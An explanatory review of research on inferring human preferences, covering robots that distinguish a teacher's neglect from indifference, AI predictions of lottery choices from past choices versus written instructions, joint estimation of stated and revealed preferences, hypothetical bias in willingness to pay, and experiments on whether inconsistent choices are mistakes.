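The method assumes that people are consistent about whatever they attend to. If the teacher watches the tilt of the cup, the tilt will be nearly the same in every run, while a feature she isn't watching will vary widely. The robot therefore first calculates each feature's variance, or how much it differs from run to run.

What counts as a high variance depends on the feature and the surroundings. To find out, the researchers simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features, repeatedly drew ten runs from each, and recorded the variances. This gave them two reference distributions for each feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who ignored it. The robot then scores every set of features that the real teacher might have neglected:

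P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance of feature 1 | set) × P(variance of feature 2 | set) × …

Suppose there are only two features, the tilt and the laptop. The tilt's variance is 8 times as likely if the teacher attended to the tilt as if she ignored it, and the laptop's variance is 5 times as likely if she ignored the laptop as if she attended to it. If the four possible sets of ignored features are equally likely at first, "only the laptop" scores 8 × 5 = 40, "neither" scores 8, "both" scores 5 and "only the tilt" scores 1. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 40/54, or about 74%, to her having ignored only the laptop.

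It then tells her, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations. It fits a single reward function to the old and new runs, using the model with a separate β for each feature. It assumes a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else in the old runs, and the reverse in the new ones.

Only the new runs can separate neglect from indifference. The variances can't, because both produce the same earlier runs. Suppose that in the new runs the teacher has two routes, one passing a unit farther from the laptop than the other. If she takes the farther route 88% of the time, the product of β and the weight is 2, so a robot that assumes a β of 2 infers a weight of 1. If she still takes each route half the time, it infers a weight of 0.

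### Simulated teachers

The researchers first tried this on a simulated arm with four features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its distances from the laptop and from a person. A simulated teacher gave ten runs in which it neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more. The robot learned the true reward function faster when it asked about the features it had diagnosed as neglected than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a robot that knew which features the teacher had neglected. When the teacher had neglected two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

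In a harder version, the researchers added four features: the distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The simulated teacher was indifferent to all four, but the robot didn't have to discover this by asking, because GPT-5.2 first removed the features it judged irrelevant. The researchers prompted it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring that feature to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result, and to drop the feature when in doubt.

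Like other methods that rely on a language model's common sense, this filter fails when people have unusual preferences. It would drop the apple even if the teacher were halfway through painting it, and keep the laptop even if it were broken and about to be thrown away. Only the robot's question could then reveal that the laptop's owner doesn't care about it.

The simulation also assumed that a teacher asked only about irrelevant objects would carry on as before. That's a reasonable guess about how indifferent people respond to being asked, but it would have to be checked in an experiment.

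### Twelve people and a real robot

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Each gave three runs for each of two tasks under three conditions. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier runs that had neglected either the person or the laptop, so the participants were filling gaps they had not created.

| What the robot did before the new runs | Average change in reward |
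|---|---|
| Asked for runs without guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would move, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature, then asked | +0.021 |

The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but they are small. Naming the feature raised rewards by about 2% of their range across all the test paths.

Most of this gain came from how the robot interpreted the new runs. The robot changed β between the old and new runs only when it had named the feature. When the researchers removed this weighting, the same runs lowered the reward by 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183 in every comparison). Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to. This is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but there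 is still little evidence that people's runs taught the robot more about the neglected feature.

The distances support the same conclusion. People kept the cup about as far from the laptop when the robot named the laptop (0.380 on the researchers' scale) as when it gave no guidance (0.378). But the distances varied more from person to person when the robot named the laptop, because people understood the request in two ways. Some thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and moved the cup closer than before, while others kept it as far away as they could. A robot might conclude that the first group cared less about the laptop than they did.

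There is better evidence that naming a feature redirects attention. When the robot named a feature, most people reported concentrating on it, whereas those who had watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. Naming a feature also made people less consistent about everything else. When the robot asked about the person, for example, participants' average distances from the laptop were 3.4 times as spread out as without guidance.

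### Who was missing from the study

The researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, and repeated this before each condition. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of attention, but it means that a robot that attributed every varying feature to neglect, and none to indifference, would have been right every time.

The table shows how the method should work with four different teachers, all of whose early runs vary in their distance from the laptop.

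| Teacher | Runs after the robot names the laptop | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Cares, but wasn't paying attention | Keep clear of it | She cares (right) |
| Cares, but a stiff elbow stops her steering round it | Still vary | She doesn't care (wrong) |
| Doesn't care | Still vary | She doesn't care (right) |
| Doesn't care, but thinks the robot wants her to avoid it | Keep clear of it | She cares (wrong) |

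The study was designed around the inattentive teacher, so it doesn't measure how often the robot would make either mistake with the other teachers. Three new runs would also be very few for recognising indifference. A teacher who picks between two routes at random has a one in four chance of taking the same route all three times, which would look like a preference.

Merker and colleagues note some of these limits, including the small sample and a model that treats attention as fixed and all-or-nothing, when real attention can shift during a single run. They expect the language model to filter out most features that people are indifferent to, but they also suggest that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations, which would let the owner of the broken laptop say no.

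### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

The closest later study is *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers. The robot shows people two recorded runs and asks which they prefer. This would help the teacher with the stiff elbow, who can choose a run that she couldn't have performed.

The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features but discards its conclusions about neglected ones, so it doesn't have to use its first questions to correct a false belief. It assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulations, this method improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a robot that started from everything the demonstrations seemed to show.

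Twelve people then answered ten questions per task about the coffee robot. Discarding the misleading conclusions and telling people which feature to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. They also reported much less physical demand than people who had given demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), though overall workload did not differ significantly.

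The follow-up, however, is a weaker test of this question. The researchers again told every participant that all four features mattered. A simulated teacher produced the careless runs, and the robot received a correct list of the neglected features. Participants could choose only run A or run B, so they couldn't say the two were equally good.

The new method is more cautious about irrelevant features. GPT-5.2 judges each feature ten times, and the robot pulls the feature's weight towards zero in proportion to the number of judgments against it. But six judgments against a feature still produce 60% of the full pull, and the split measures how consistently the model judges the feature, which may have little to do with how much people differ over it. When the robot tells people to focus on the laptop, it also assumes that their answers reflect nothing else, so those answers can't correct a mistake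 about the apple.

### When a question produces the preference

An indifferent teacher may start avoiding the laptop because the robot brought it up. In the May study, the robot asked people to show it how to move while "focusing on" the named feature, and the researchers had told them to demonstrate just what the robot didn't understand. Someone who didn't care about the laptop could easily have taken this as an instruction to avoid it.

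Keeping clear of the laptop would then be weak evidence, like the obvious reason for choosing a toy box, because many indifferent teachers would do it too. A robot could allow for this if it had an estimate of how many would, but neither study measured that number.

A question can also lead someone to form a new preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. People could answer directly or, if unsure, ask for examples or a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

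Saracay and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct preferences as they learn about the options. But people who had been offered help may also have felt they ought to answer, since the researchers counted any preference that people wrote down. The difference matters to a robot. If the teacher learns that spilt coffee can ruin a laptop and from then on wants the cup kept away, the robot should respect that, even though she was indifferent before. If she was only being agreeable, the robot will take a longer path with no benefit to her.

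### Why people ignore things

Economists have studied real indifference in people, though not with robots. In a choice experiment, people choose between options described by several attributes, and some seem to ignore an attribute, which economists call *attribute non-attendance*. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored an attribute. Some said it made no difference to them. Others said they were simplifying the task, but their choices showed that they had not ignored the attribute completely.

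*Decision heuristic or preference?* studied German tourists choosing between Danish fishing sites. Their explanations for ignoring attributes matched a difference in their behaviour, which is encouraging. Between 13% and 84% of those who ignored attributes did so because they found them unimportant. That range is too wide for a robot to safely assume that people don't care about an attribute they ignore, or that they do.

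*Decision heuristic or preference?* tests the explanations without asking. It uses choices by managers in Britain's National Health Service between packages of support for dealing with poorly performing clinicians. Some managers had used such support before, which should have made the choices easier. If managers ignored attributes to save effort, the experienced ones should have ignored fewer. But they ignored more, and the model estimated that only 5% of them considered all five attributes, compared with 17% of the others. This suggests that many had learned which attributes they didn't need. But managers who had sought help may have differed from the rest in other ways.

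The estimated value of the service depends on why managers ignored it. About 52% of experienced managers ignored whether a package included help with facilitation. Suppose those who considered it would pay £100 for it, and everyone considered the price. Facilitation is then worth £100 to the average manager if the others were only saving effort, but £48 if they didn't want it.

People who seem to ignore an attribute may instead care about it a little. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, found that estimated rates of ignoring attributes fell substantially, and sometimes to nothing, once their model allowed people to differ in how much they cared. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* reports a similar fall, although some health workers still seemed to ignore attributes altogether. A robot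 that classifies people only as neglectful or indifferent will misjudge anyone whose preference is weak.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would need people who really don't care about some of the features, and the researchers would have to know who those people are. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) offers a way to identify them. In that study, 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus, and most of them revealed at least one indifference. People could also watch pairs of runs that differ only in how close the cup passes to a laptop, and choose both if they don't mind. As a check, the researchers could add a few pence to one run and later to the other. An indifferent person would choose whichever run had the money, and raising the sum would show how much the others cared. The researchers would need to do this weeks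 before the experiment and hide the laptop among other features, or the test would remind people of it.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to teach the robot in comfort, while counting tones aloud, or with a brace on one elbow. This would change what people can do without changing what they want. *Differential attention to attributes in stated preference research* describes an experiment in progress that uses the same principle by covering up information about health risks and making people wait a random time to see it. Eye-tracking, which *Lost in the crowd?* uses to measure which attributes people look at, could confirm whether a teacher had noticed the laptop.

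The robot wouldn't know which group anyone belonged to, and no language model would remove features beforehand. With some people it would say nothing about the laptop, with others it would name the laptop and request new runs, and with the rest it would ask whether the distance mattered. The answers should separate "it doesn't matter to me" from "I can't tell". *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests language models that stand in for users, and similarly gives them one option for indifference and another for too little information. The order of questions also matters. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), an AI that plans trips may ask which direction someone prefers on an attribute and then how important it is. An indifferent person asked about direction first may invent a preference in order to answer.

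The main results would be two error rates: the share of indifferent people the robot mistakes for people who care, and the share of people who care that it mistakes for indifferent. Average reward can hide both errors. Some weeks later, everyone would choose between runs again, with no distraction and no mention of the laptop. If the indifferent people the robot had asked now avoided the laptop more often than those it hadn't asked, the question would have created a lasting preference. If they had avoided it only while the robot was asking, they were probably being obliging.

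This would take many more than 12 people. If six of the 12 were indifferent and the robot judged all six correctly, its true error rate with indifferent people could still be as high as 39%. If the robot misjudged 20% of indifferent people with one way of asking and 40% with another, the researchers would need to test each way on about 80 indifferent people to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

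## Do words or past choices better predict what a person will choose?

We can check what an AI has learned about a person by having it predict her next choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used this check to compare words with behaviour. They gave one AI a person's past choices between lotteries and another AI the same person's written instructions, then compared both AIs' predictions with what the person chose next.

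### The lottery experiment

The results cover 267 US adults who took part online. Each began by choosing one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy. For example, a 70% chance of $4 and otherwise $2 is plainly better than a 60% chance of $3 and otherwise $1. Five pairs were hard, such as $2 for certain against an even chance of $4 or nothing.

The other six pairs tested for reversals that economists have known about since the 1950s. Many people prefer $3 for sure to an 80% chance of $4. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4, and some of the same people now prefer the chance of $4. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, dividing the chances this way should not change anyone's preference.

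People then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their 13 choices. Their bonus might depend on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these choices would be used to judge the AIs, because people might then have tried to be consistent with what they had written.

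Both AIs ran on Claude Opus 4.5. They predicted this share of the new choices correctly:

| Lottery pairs | AI with past choices | AI with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |
| Easy | 99% | 95% |
| Testing for reversals | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 69% | 67% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is less than half a lottery pair out of 13. Both AIs did better for nearly everyone than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Part of that advantage over guessing doesn't depend on knowing the person, because almost anybody would choose the same way in the easy pairs.

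A simple formula predicted people's choices with 75% accuracy, as well as the AI did when given their past choices. The formula was a noisily rational model with two numbers for each person, one for how cautious they were about risk and one for how reliably they chose.

### Difficulty in describing a preference

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. When the AI used people's instructions to predict the choices they had made just before writing those instructions, it was right only 70% of the time, even though the choices had been on the screen.

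They then had Claude write instructions from the same 13 choices. An AI given these instructions predicted 80% of the old choices and 73% of the new ones, statistically indistinguishable from the results of using the choices directly. A written description can therefore convey nearly everything useful in the choices, but people's own descriptions usually didn't. The closer a person's instructions were in meaning to Claude's, the smaller the gap between the two AIs.

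A person may want an AI to choose as she would but lack the skill to tell it how. Suppose she writes, "Take the highest chance of winning." That fits her choice of a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4. But when she chooses between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4, the chances seem so close to her that she goes for the larger prize. An AI that follows her instruction will pick the $3 lottery, wrongly treating her failure to mention the size of the prize as a sign that she doesn't care about it.

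The results for people with such reversals fit this explanation. Among people who showed no reversals, the AI given the choices was right about 78% of the time and the AI given the instructions about 77%. Among people who showed all four reversals that the experiment could detect, the figures were 67% and 61%. The evidence that the gap widens was only marginal with Claude, but it was stronger when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4.

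Lotteries may also be unusually hard to write about. In the study of rental homes by Morris and colleagues, people were much better at saying which attributes they had weighed than how they had combined them. Choosing a lottery consists almost entirely of combining chances with prizes.

People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546, so some people may not have tried very hard. An AI does not always write better instructions than a person, though. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and used them to make predictions, it predicted 71% of the new choices correctly, no better than the 72% it achieved with people's own instructions. With Claude's instructions, it reached 74%.

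### Choosing which AI to trust

Before seeing the new lotteries, people decided whether to give an AI acting for them their past choices or their instructions. Most (61%) gave it their choices. But 36% of all participants picked the source that gave worse predictions. Nearly half of those who gave instructions would have done better with their choices, and 29% of those who gave their choices would have done better with instructions.

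People were generally trying to pick the better AI, since 82% chose one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who relied on their instructions expected them to predict better than their past choices would, but on average the instructions predicted worse. Their instructions were also less useful than those of people who handed over their choices.

When people explained their decision, 76% mentioned the AI's ability, but only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate. A person who can't describe her preferences well may therefore not realise that this is a reason to let the AI see her choices.

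### When the two sources conflict

Claude's predictions were right 72% of the time when it had both the choices and the instructions, which is worse than when it had the choices alone. The drop in accuracy came from the 26% of cases in which the two sources led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions in 66% of these cases, although predictions based on the choices were more often right.

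GPT-5.4 handled the same 891 conflicts differently and followed the choices in 60% of them. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude. The overall results imply that always following the choices would have been right about 56% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may have had some ability to identify when the instructions were the better guide.

When GPT-5.4 made all the predictions, it was right 74% of the time with choices, 72% with instructions and 74% with both. So the small advantage of choices isn't specific to one model, but the effect of combining choices and instructions varies by model. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training emphasizes a user's stated goals more than OpenAI's does, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

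Siding with the instructions lowered Claude's score here, but it would sometimes be right. If Maria tells a robot that she wants the plates up high, but her choices over the past ten years suggest that she will put them on the low shelf in the evening, the robot should not ignore what she said just because it is a poor predictor of what she will do.

### Later choices as a yardstick

For all these percentages, a prediction is correct if it matches what the person chose next. This is a reasonable test of prediction but a worse test of whether an AI knows what the person wants, because she may make the same mistake in her earlier and later choices.

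Suppose a woman wants the lottery with the higher average payment and says so in her instructions, but large top prizes distract her. When the lottery with the larger top prize has the lower average, she picks it 70% of the time. An AI that learns this from her past choices will always predict that lottery and be right 70% of the time on such pairs. An AI that follows her instructions will predict the other lottery and be right 30% of the time. But if the two averages differ by 50 cents and the AI chooses for her, the one that follows her instructions will earn her 50 cents more per choice on average.

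Random slips don't favour either source, so the AI that learns from choices gains an unfair advantage only from mistakes that people repeat. If someone picks the lottery she wants 80% of the time and slips at random otherwise, an AI that knew her preferences perfectly would still score only 80%. For the same reason, 74% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

This leaves another way to explain why past choices helped most with people who showed reversals. Someone may switch to the larger prize because she has a real taste for certainty that is hard to describe, or because she misjudges the chances in the same way each time. The AI that had her past choices would predict her well in either case. To tell which is true, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether she stands by her choices after someone points out the inconsistency.

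Ellis and Huang used lotteries partly to avoid this problem, since temptation and the wish to make a good impression play little part in them. Where these do matter, they note, a person's true preference can be unclear. The student who wants to be asleep by eleven is an example. From a month of her evenings, an AI would predict that she will be watching videos at one in the morning. An AI that instead believed what she said about sleep would be wrong every night, if judged by what she later chose.

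The experiment also favoured past choices as a predictor because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Two of the new pairs were old pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten. An AI booking a flight from Melbourne to Washington would get little help from a record of lottery choices and a good deal from a sentence or two of instructions. Even then, as Ellis and Huang point out, a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight may not think to rule out an extremely long layover.

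### Estimating from both sources together

Economists who have both kinds of evidence often fit a single model to them instead of choosing between them. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed a way to do this for travel decisions in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Their method, *joint estimation*, allows for bias and extra noise in what people say.

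A later application by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, sets out the formulas. In the notation used for the coffee robot, they are:

P(real choice) ∝ exp(θ·x + α·w)

P(stated choice) ∝ exp(μ × (θ·x + γ·z))

Here x contains the features that affect both real choices and answers, such as time and price, and θ·x is their weighted sum. The term α·w covers influences that appear only in real choices, such as habit. The term γ·z covers influences that appear only in answers, such as a wish to please the interviewer or the appeal of a service that doesn't exist yet.

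The *scale* μ measures how reliably survey answers follow the weights compared with real choices. It works like a rationality parameter for the survey, with the parameter for real choices fixed at 1. If answers are noisier than choices, μ is below 1. The method searches for the values of θ, α, γ and μ that make the two sets of data jointly most probable.

Suppose many commuters choose between a free old road and a toll road that saves 18 minutes. When the toll road costs £3, 27% take it, and when it costs £2, half do. The log-odds of taking the toll road are the logarithm of the chance of taking it divided by the chance of not taking it. They are −1 at £3 and 0 at £2, so each extra pound lowers them by 1.

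The toll road always saves 18 minutes, so real choices show only that the time saved and everything else about the road, including its tunnel, are together worth £2, not how much commuters value the time alone. A survey can ask about roads that save more or less time. Suppose that in the answers each extra pound lowers the log-odds of choosing the toll road by 0.5, and each extra ten minutes saved raises them by 1. Ten minutes are then worth £2, so an hour is worth £12.

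A pound has half as much effect on answers as on real choices, so μ is 0.5. Ten minutes should therefore raise the log-odds of real choices by 2. At £12 an hour, the 18 minutes are worth £3.60, so everything else about the road must be worth −£1.60.

Now suppose engineers improve the toll road so that it saves 28 minutes, and the toll stays at £3. Suppose also that 62% of commuters had told the survey they would take the road as it was, when only 27% did. The forecasts are:

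| Evidence | Share expected to take the improved road |
|---|---|
| Real choices only, assuming that nothing but time and toll matters | 53% |
| Survey answers only | 82% |
| Current real share plus the survey's effect of time, ignoring μ | 50% |
| Joint estimation, with μ | 73% |

The survey gives the trade-off between time and money, and the real choices show how many people take the road. Neither source alone is enough to determine μ, just as demonstrations alone are not enough to determine β.

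### What joint estimation has to assume

The example works because one μ applies to the whole survey. But the survey results would be the same if the answers were no noisier than real choices and people just took a hypothetical toll half as seriously as one they have to pay. An hour would then be worth only £6, and half the commuters would take the improved road, but joint estimation would still give £12 and 73%. As with the coffee robot, the data no longer determine the weights if each feature can have its own reliability.

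Someone also has to decide what the term α·w means. Morikawa and colleagues keep it in their forecasts because they want to predict what people will do. The effort of lifting plates with a bad shoulder would belong in this term, since it affects what Maria does in the evenings but not what she says she would want if lifting took no effort. A forecast of where she will put the plates should include that effort, but a robot that can do the lifting should leave it out. Similarly, the −£1.60 for the toll road could come from a dislike of tunnels, which a navigation app should respect, or from a false belief about traffic, which it should correct.

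The rail study shows how much estimates based on past choices and on people's answers can differ. In one corridor, four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. These trains cost no more than ordinary ones and were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch if it ran more of them. Morikawa and colleagues combined 255 real journeys with 434 answers from bus and car passengers. The estimated value of an hour on a business trip was about 1,500 yen from the journeys, 400 from the answers and 560 from the joint model. These figures are rough, because the estimated effect of travel time was not significantly different from zero in any of the three models.

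The joint model forecast that raising the number of high-grade trains to 13 would add about 289,000 rail trips a year to the existing 5.4 million. Making the journey 10% faster would add only about 12,000. The model reproduced current ridership almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for the forecast, since the researchers had fitted the model to the current shares. They had no later figures to test the forecast against.

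According to *Combining RP and SP data*, a widely used version of joint estimation treats every observation as independent, although each person usually answers several survey questions. Someone who exaggerates once may do so every time, so ten answers from her are less informative than one answer from each of ten people.

### Using answers to sort people

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* that earlier methods assume too close a link between what people say and what they do. Their own method uses people's answers only to identify which people are alike. A job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting each job differs from one who reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it is low, even if both overstate how willing they are to work.

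Suppose researchers want to know how many people would be out of work if everyone were in poor health. People's answers suggest that half the population is sensitive to health and half is not. Among people already in poor health, 50% of the sensitive group and 20% of the others are out of work. If the sensitive group makes up 80% of those in poor health, 44% of people in poor health are out of work. To estimate the figure if everyone were in poor health, the researchers weight the groups by their shares of the whole population, which gives 35%. This estimate doesn't require anyone's stated chance of working to be accurate, but it does assume that the answers capture every trait that affects both people's health and their decisions about work.

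Méango and colleagues applied this approach to an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or poor. The answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. People's work status two years later implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller figure. The estimate doesn't show how many of those who stopped working were glad to retire and how many wanted to keep working but were too ill.

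## What explains a conflict between what people say and what they choose?

Helen tells an AI assistant on her phone that she wants to exercise three evenings a week. Six months later she hasn't exercised once, and she spends most evenings watching short videos. The assistant could believe what she said and conclude that something is stopping her, or go by what she does and conclude that she doesn't want to exercise. In the lottery experiment with AI agents, past choices were the better predictor, and here they would predict every evening correctly. But the assistant can't learn from a forecast that Helen will stay at home whether she would like help getting out.

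### Seven explanations and four tests

Three kinds of incapacity could keep Helen from exercising. Her knee may hurt, she may not know about the free class nearby, or she may intend to go but give in to the temptation to stay on the sofa every evening.

She may also have said yes to impress her doctor, who reads the app's reports. She may have said it because saying yes had no consequences for her and took less thought than answering honestly. She may have meant it in January and changed her mind since. Or she may have no settled preference, so her answer depends on who asks, when, and how.

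The assistant can test these explanations by removing the obstacle, changing who hears the answer, attaching something real to it, or repeating the question later. For the third test, suppose it offers her either £20 or a month of help suited to her obstacle, such as swimming sessions that spare her knee or a friend who collects her. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts roughly the following:

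| Explanation | Obstacle removed | Asked in private | £20 or a month of help | Asked again weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Starts exercising | Still yes | Takes the help | Still yes |
| Ignorance | Starts once she knows | Still yes | Takes the help | Still yes |
| Weak self-control | Starts | Still yes | Takes the help if she decides in advance | Yes in the morning, no on the sofa |
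| Wish to look good | Stays at home | No | Takes the money if nobody is watching | Yes to her doctor |
| Costless answer | Stays at home | Still yes | Takes the money | Probably yes, with little thought |
| Changed mind | Stays at home | No | Takes the money | No |
| No settled preference | Could do either | May change | Depends on the wording | May change |

Offering someone a choice between money and help shows whether they care about a goal only if the help suits the obstacle. If Helen had a bad knee and the assistant offered her £20 or a month of running classes, she would take the money, just as she would if she didn't care about exercise. She might also take it because her rent is due.

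Removing an obstacle can mislead the assistant too, because another obstacle may remain. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Helen wants to exercise, and arranges treatment that cures her knee. If she wants to exercise, there is still a 50% chance that something else, such as working late, keeps her at home. If she doesn't want to, she stays at home 95% of the time. When she stays at home, the probability that she wants to exercise falls only to 34%. And if a friend turns up at her door and she goes, it may be only because she finds it hard to refuse.

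Weak self-control and a changed mind look the same on any one evening. To tell them apart, the assistant could ask Helen on Sunday whether she would like to put down a deposit that she loses if she skips Tuesday's class. Someone who has changed her mind has no reason to agree, while someone who knows she tends to give in to the temptation to stay home may be glad to. But if Helen agrees on Sunday and asks for her deposit back on Tuesday, the assistant has learned only that she has two conflicting wishes, and it needs a normative assumption to decide which one counts. Hearing on Wednesday that she regrets staying in helps only if the assistant assumes she means it, as with other stated regret.

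### What people say they would pay

Economists have often compared what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*.

Measuring what people would really pay takes care, because a buyer has a reason to name a low price. In one common method, each person names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy. If a mug is worth £5 to her, her best plan is to say £5. If she says £8 and the price comes out at £7, she has to buy at a loss of £2. If she says £3 and the price comes out at £4, she misses a gain of £1.

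Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that had measured both what people said they would pay for a product and what they would really pay. Stated amounts were 21% higher on average, so people who said £12.10 would really have paid about £10. The gap was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods.

Other estimates are much higher. A 2018 press release about a review of 131 studies is headlined *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, and *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites an estimate of three times. Part of the difference may come from what people were valuing. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at things people buy for themselves, whereas the earlier reviews they mention concentrated on public goods, such as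 a cleaner lake. People rarely pay for public goods individually, so they have little practice doing so.

How an AI corrects what people say they would pay can change what it should do. Suppose Helen says she would pay £60 a month for exercise classes that cost £40. Dividing her figure by 1.21 gives about £50, so the assistant should book the classes. Dividing it by two or three gives £30 or £20, so the assistant shouldn't book them.

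An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose ten people each say they would pay £60, but on average they would really pay £30. All ten may be doubling their figure, or five may mean what they say while the other five would pay nothing. In the second case, halving everyone's answer gives the wrong figure for all ten, and the assistant would refuse to book classes for five people who want them.

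People may also pay less than they sincerely said they would because they don't have the money. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected hypothetical bias to grow with a product's value because hypothetical questions don't hold people to their budgets. Someone may think a £2,000 bicycle is worth the price but be unable to find the money. The hypothetical question removes that obstacle, much as the robot did when it asked Maria about the high cupboard "if it took you no effort". A researcher who treats all hypothetical bias as exaggeration will therefore underestimate how interested poor people are.

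Schmidt and Bijmolt compared two ways of finding out what people would pay for a product. One is to ask them directly, and the other is to have them choose among several products with different features and prices and work out the amount from their choices. The bias was about 10 percentage points larger with the second method, which marketing textbooks recommend because it is supposed to resemble shopping and draw less attention to the price. Robots often learn from comparisons between two options, and this result suggests that comparisons are no more reliable than plain questions when nothing depends on the answer.

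Researchers have tried to make hypothetical answers more realistic without charging anyone. They may use *cheap talk*, a short text warning people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, tell people that their answers may affect a real decision, or ask afterwards how certain they are. In their review *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) found that all three methods helped reduce this overstatement.

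The evidence that cheap talk warnings work looks weaker on closer inspection. Xhakollari and colleagues examined 12 studies that had tested such a warning and published its wording. Only three found it clearly effective, and four had mixed results. At least two of the three successes compared hypothetical answers given with and without the warning. Lower answers after a warning may be more accurate, or people may just be doing what the warning suggests. One study of apples also included real purchases. Its warning significantly lowered what people said they would pay for just one of the attributes tested, and it did not remove all of the bias.

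### Showing people their own inconsistencies

The lottery experiment with AI agents did not settle whether people who reverse their choices are making a mistake or expressing a real preference. Helen's assistant faces a similar question. It could show her both what she said and what she did, and ask which she would like to change.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first showed people six rules that economists regard as basic to rational choice. One was transitivity, the rule that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. For each rule, people decided whether to have choices made for them according to it or to choose for themselves. One randomly selected decision determined their payment, so they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with.

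About 85% of people accepted each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation. Only about 10% accepted the opposites.

People then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they tend to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So accepting a rule did not predict whether people followed it, even though money was at stake when they accepted it.

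Finally, people saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything alone. This is how they dealt with the conflicts:

| Rule | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| An unchosen option should not affect the choice between the others | 78% | 2% | 19% |
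| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a lottery that is worse in every respect | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All the opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between a choice and one of the six rules, they kept the rule and changed the choice 79% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

The reversals in the lottery experiment with AI agents violate the independence rule. People treated only about a third of such violations as mistakes, so an AI that corrected all of them would often override choices that people keep on reflection.

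A follow-up with 500 people online gives more reason for caution, because participants may have been following whatever rule was on the screen. It tested only independence and its opposite, and people changed their choices to fit each rule in 31% of conflicts. Among people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

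In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about unchosen options. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found that people saw violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the rule about unchosen options. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken a more complicated rule.

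Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argued that the earlier design had made sensible rules look better than they were by placing them next to absurd ones. They left out the absurd rules, called the rest "choice assistants", and let people revise all their choices about a rule together. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break each rule.

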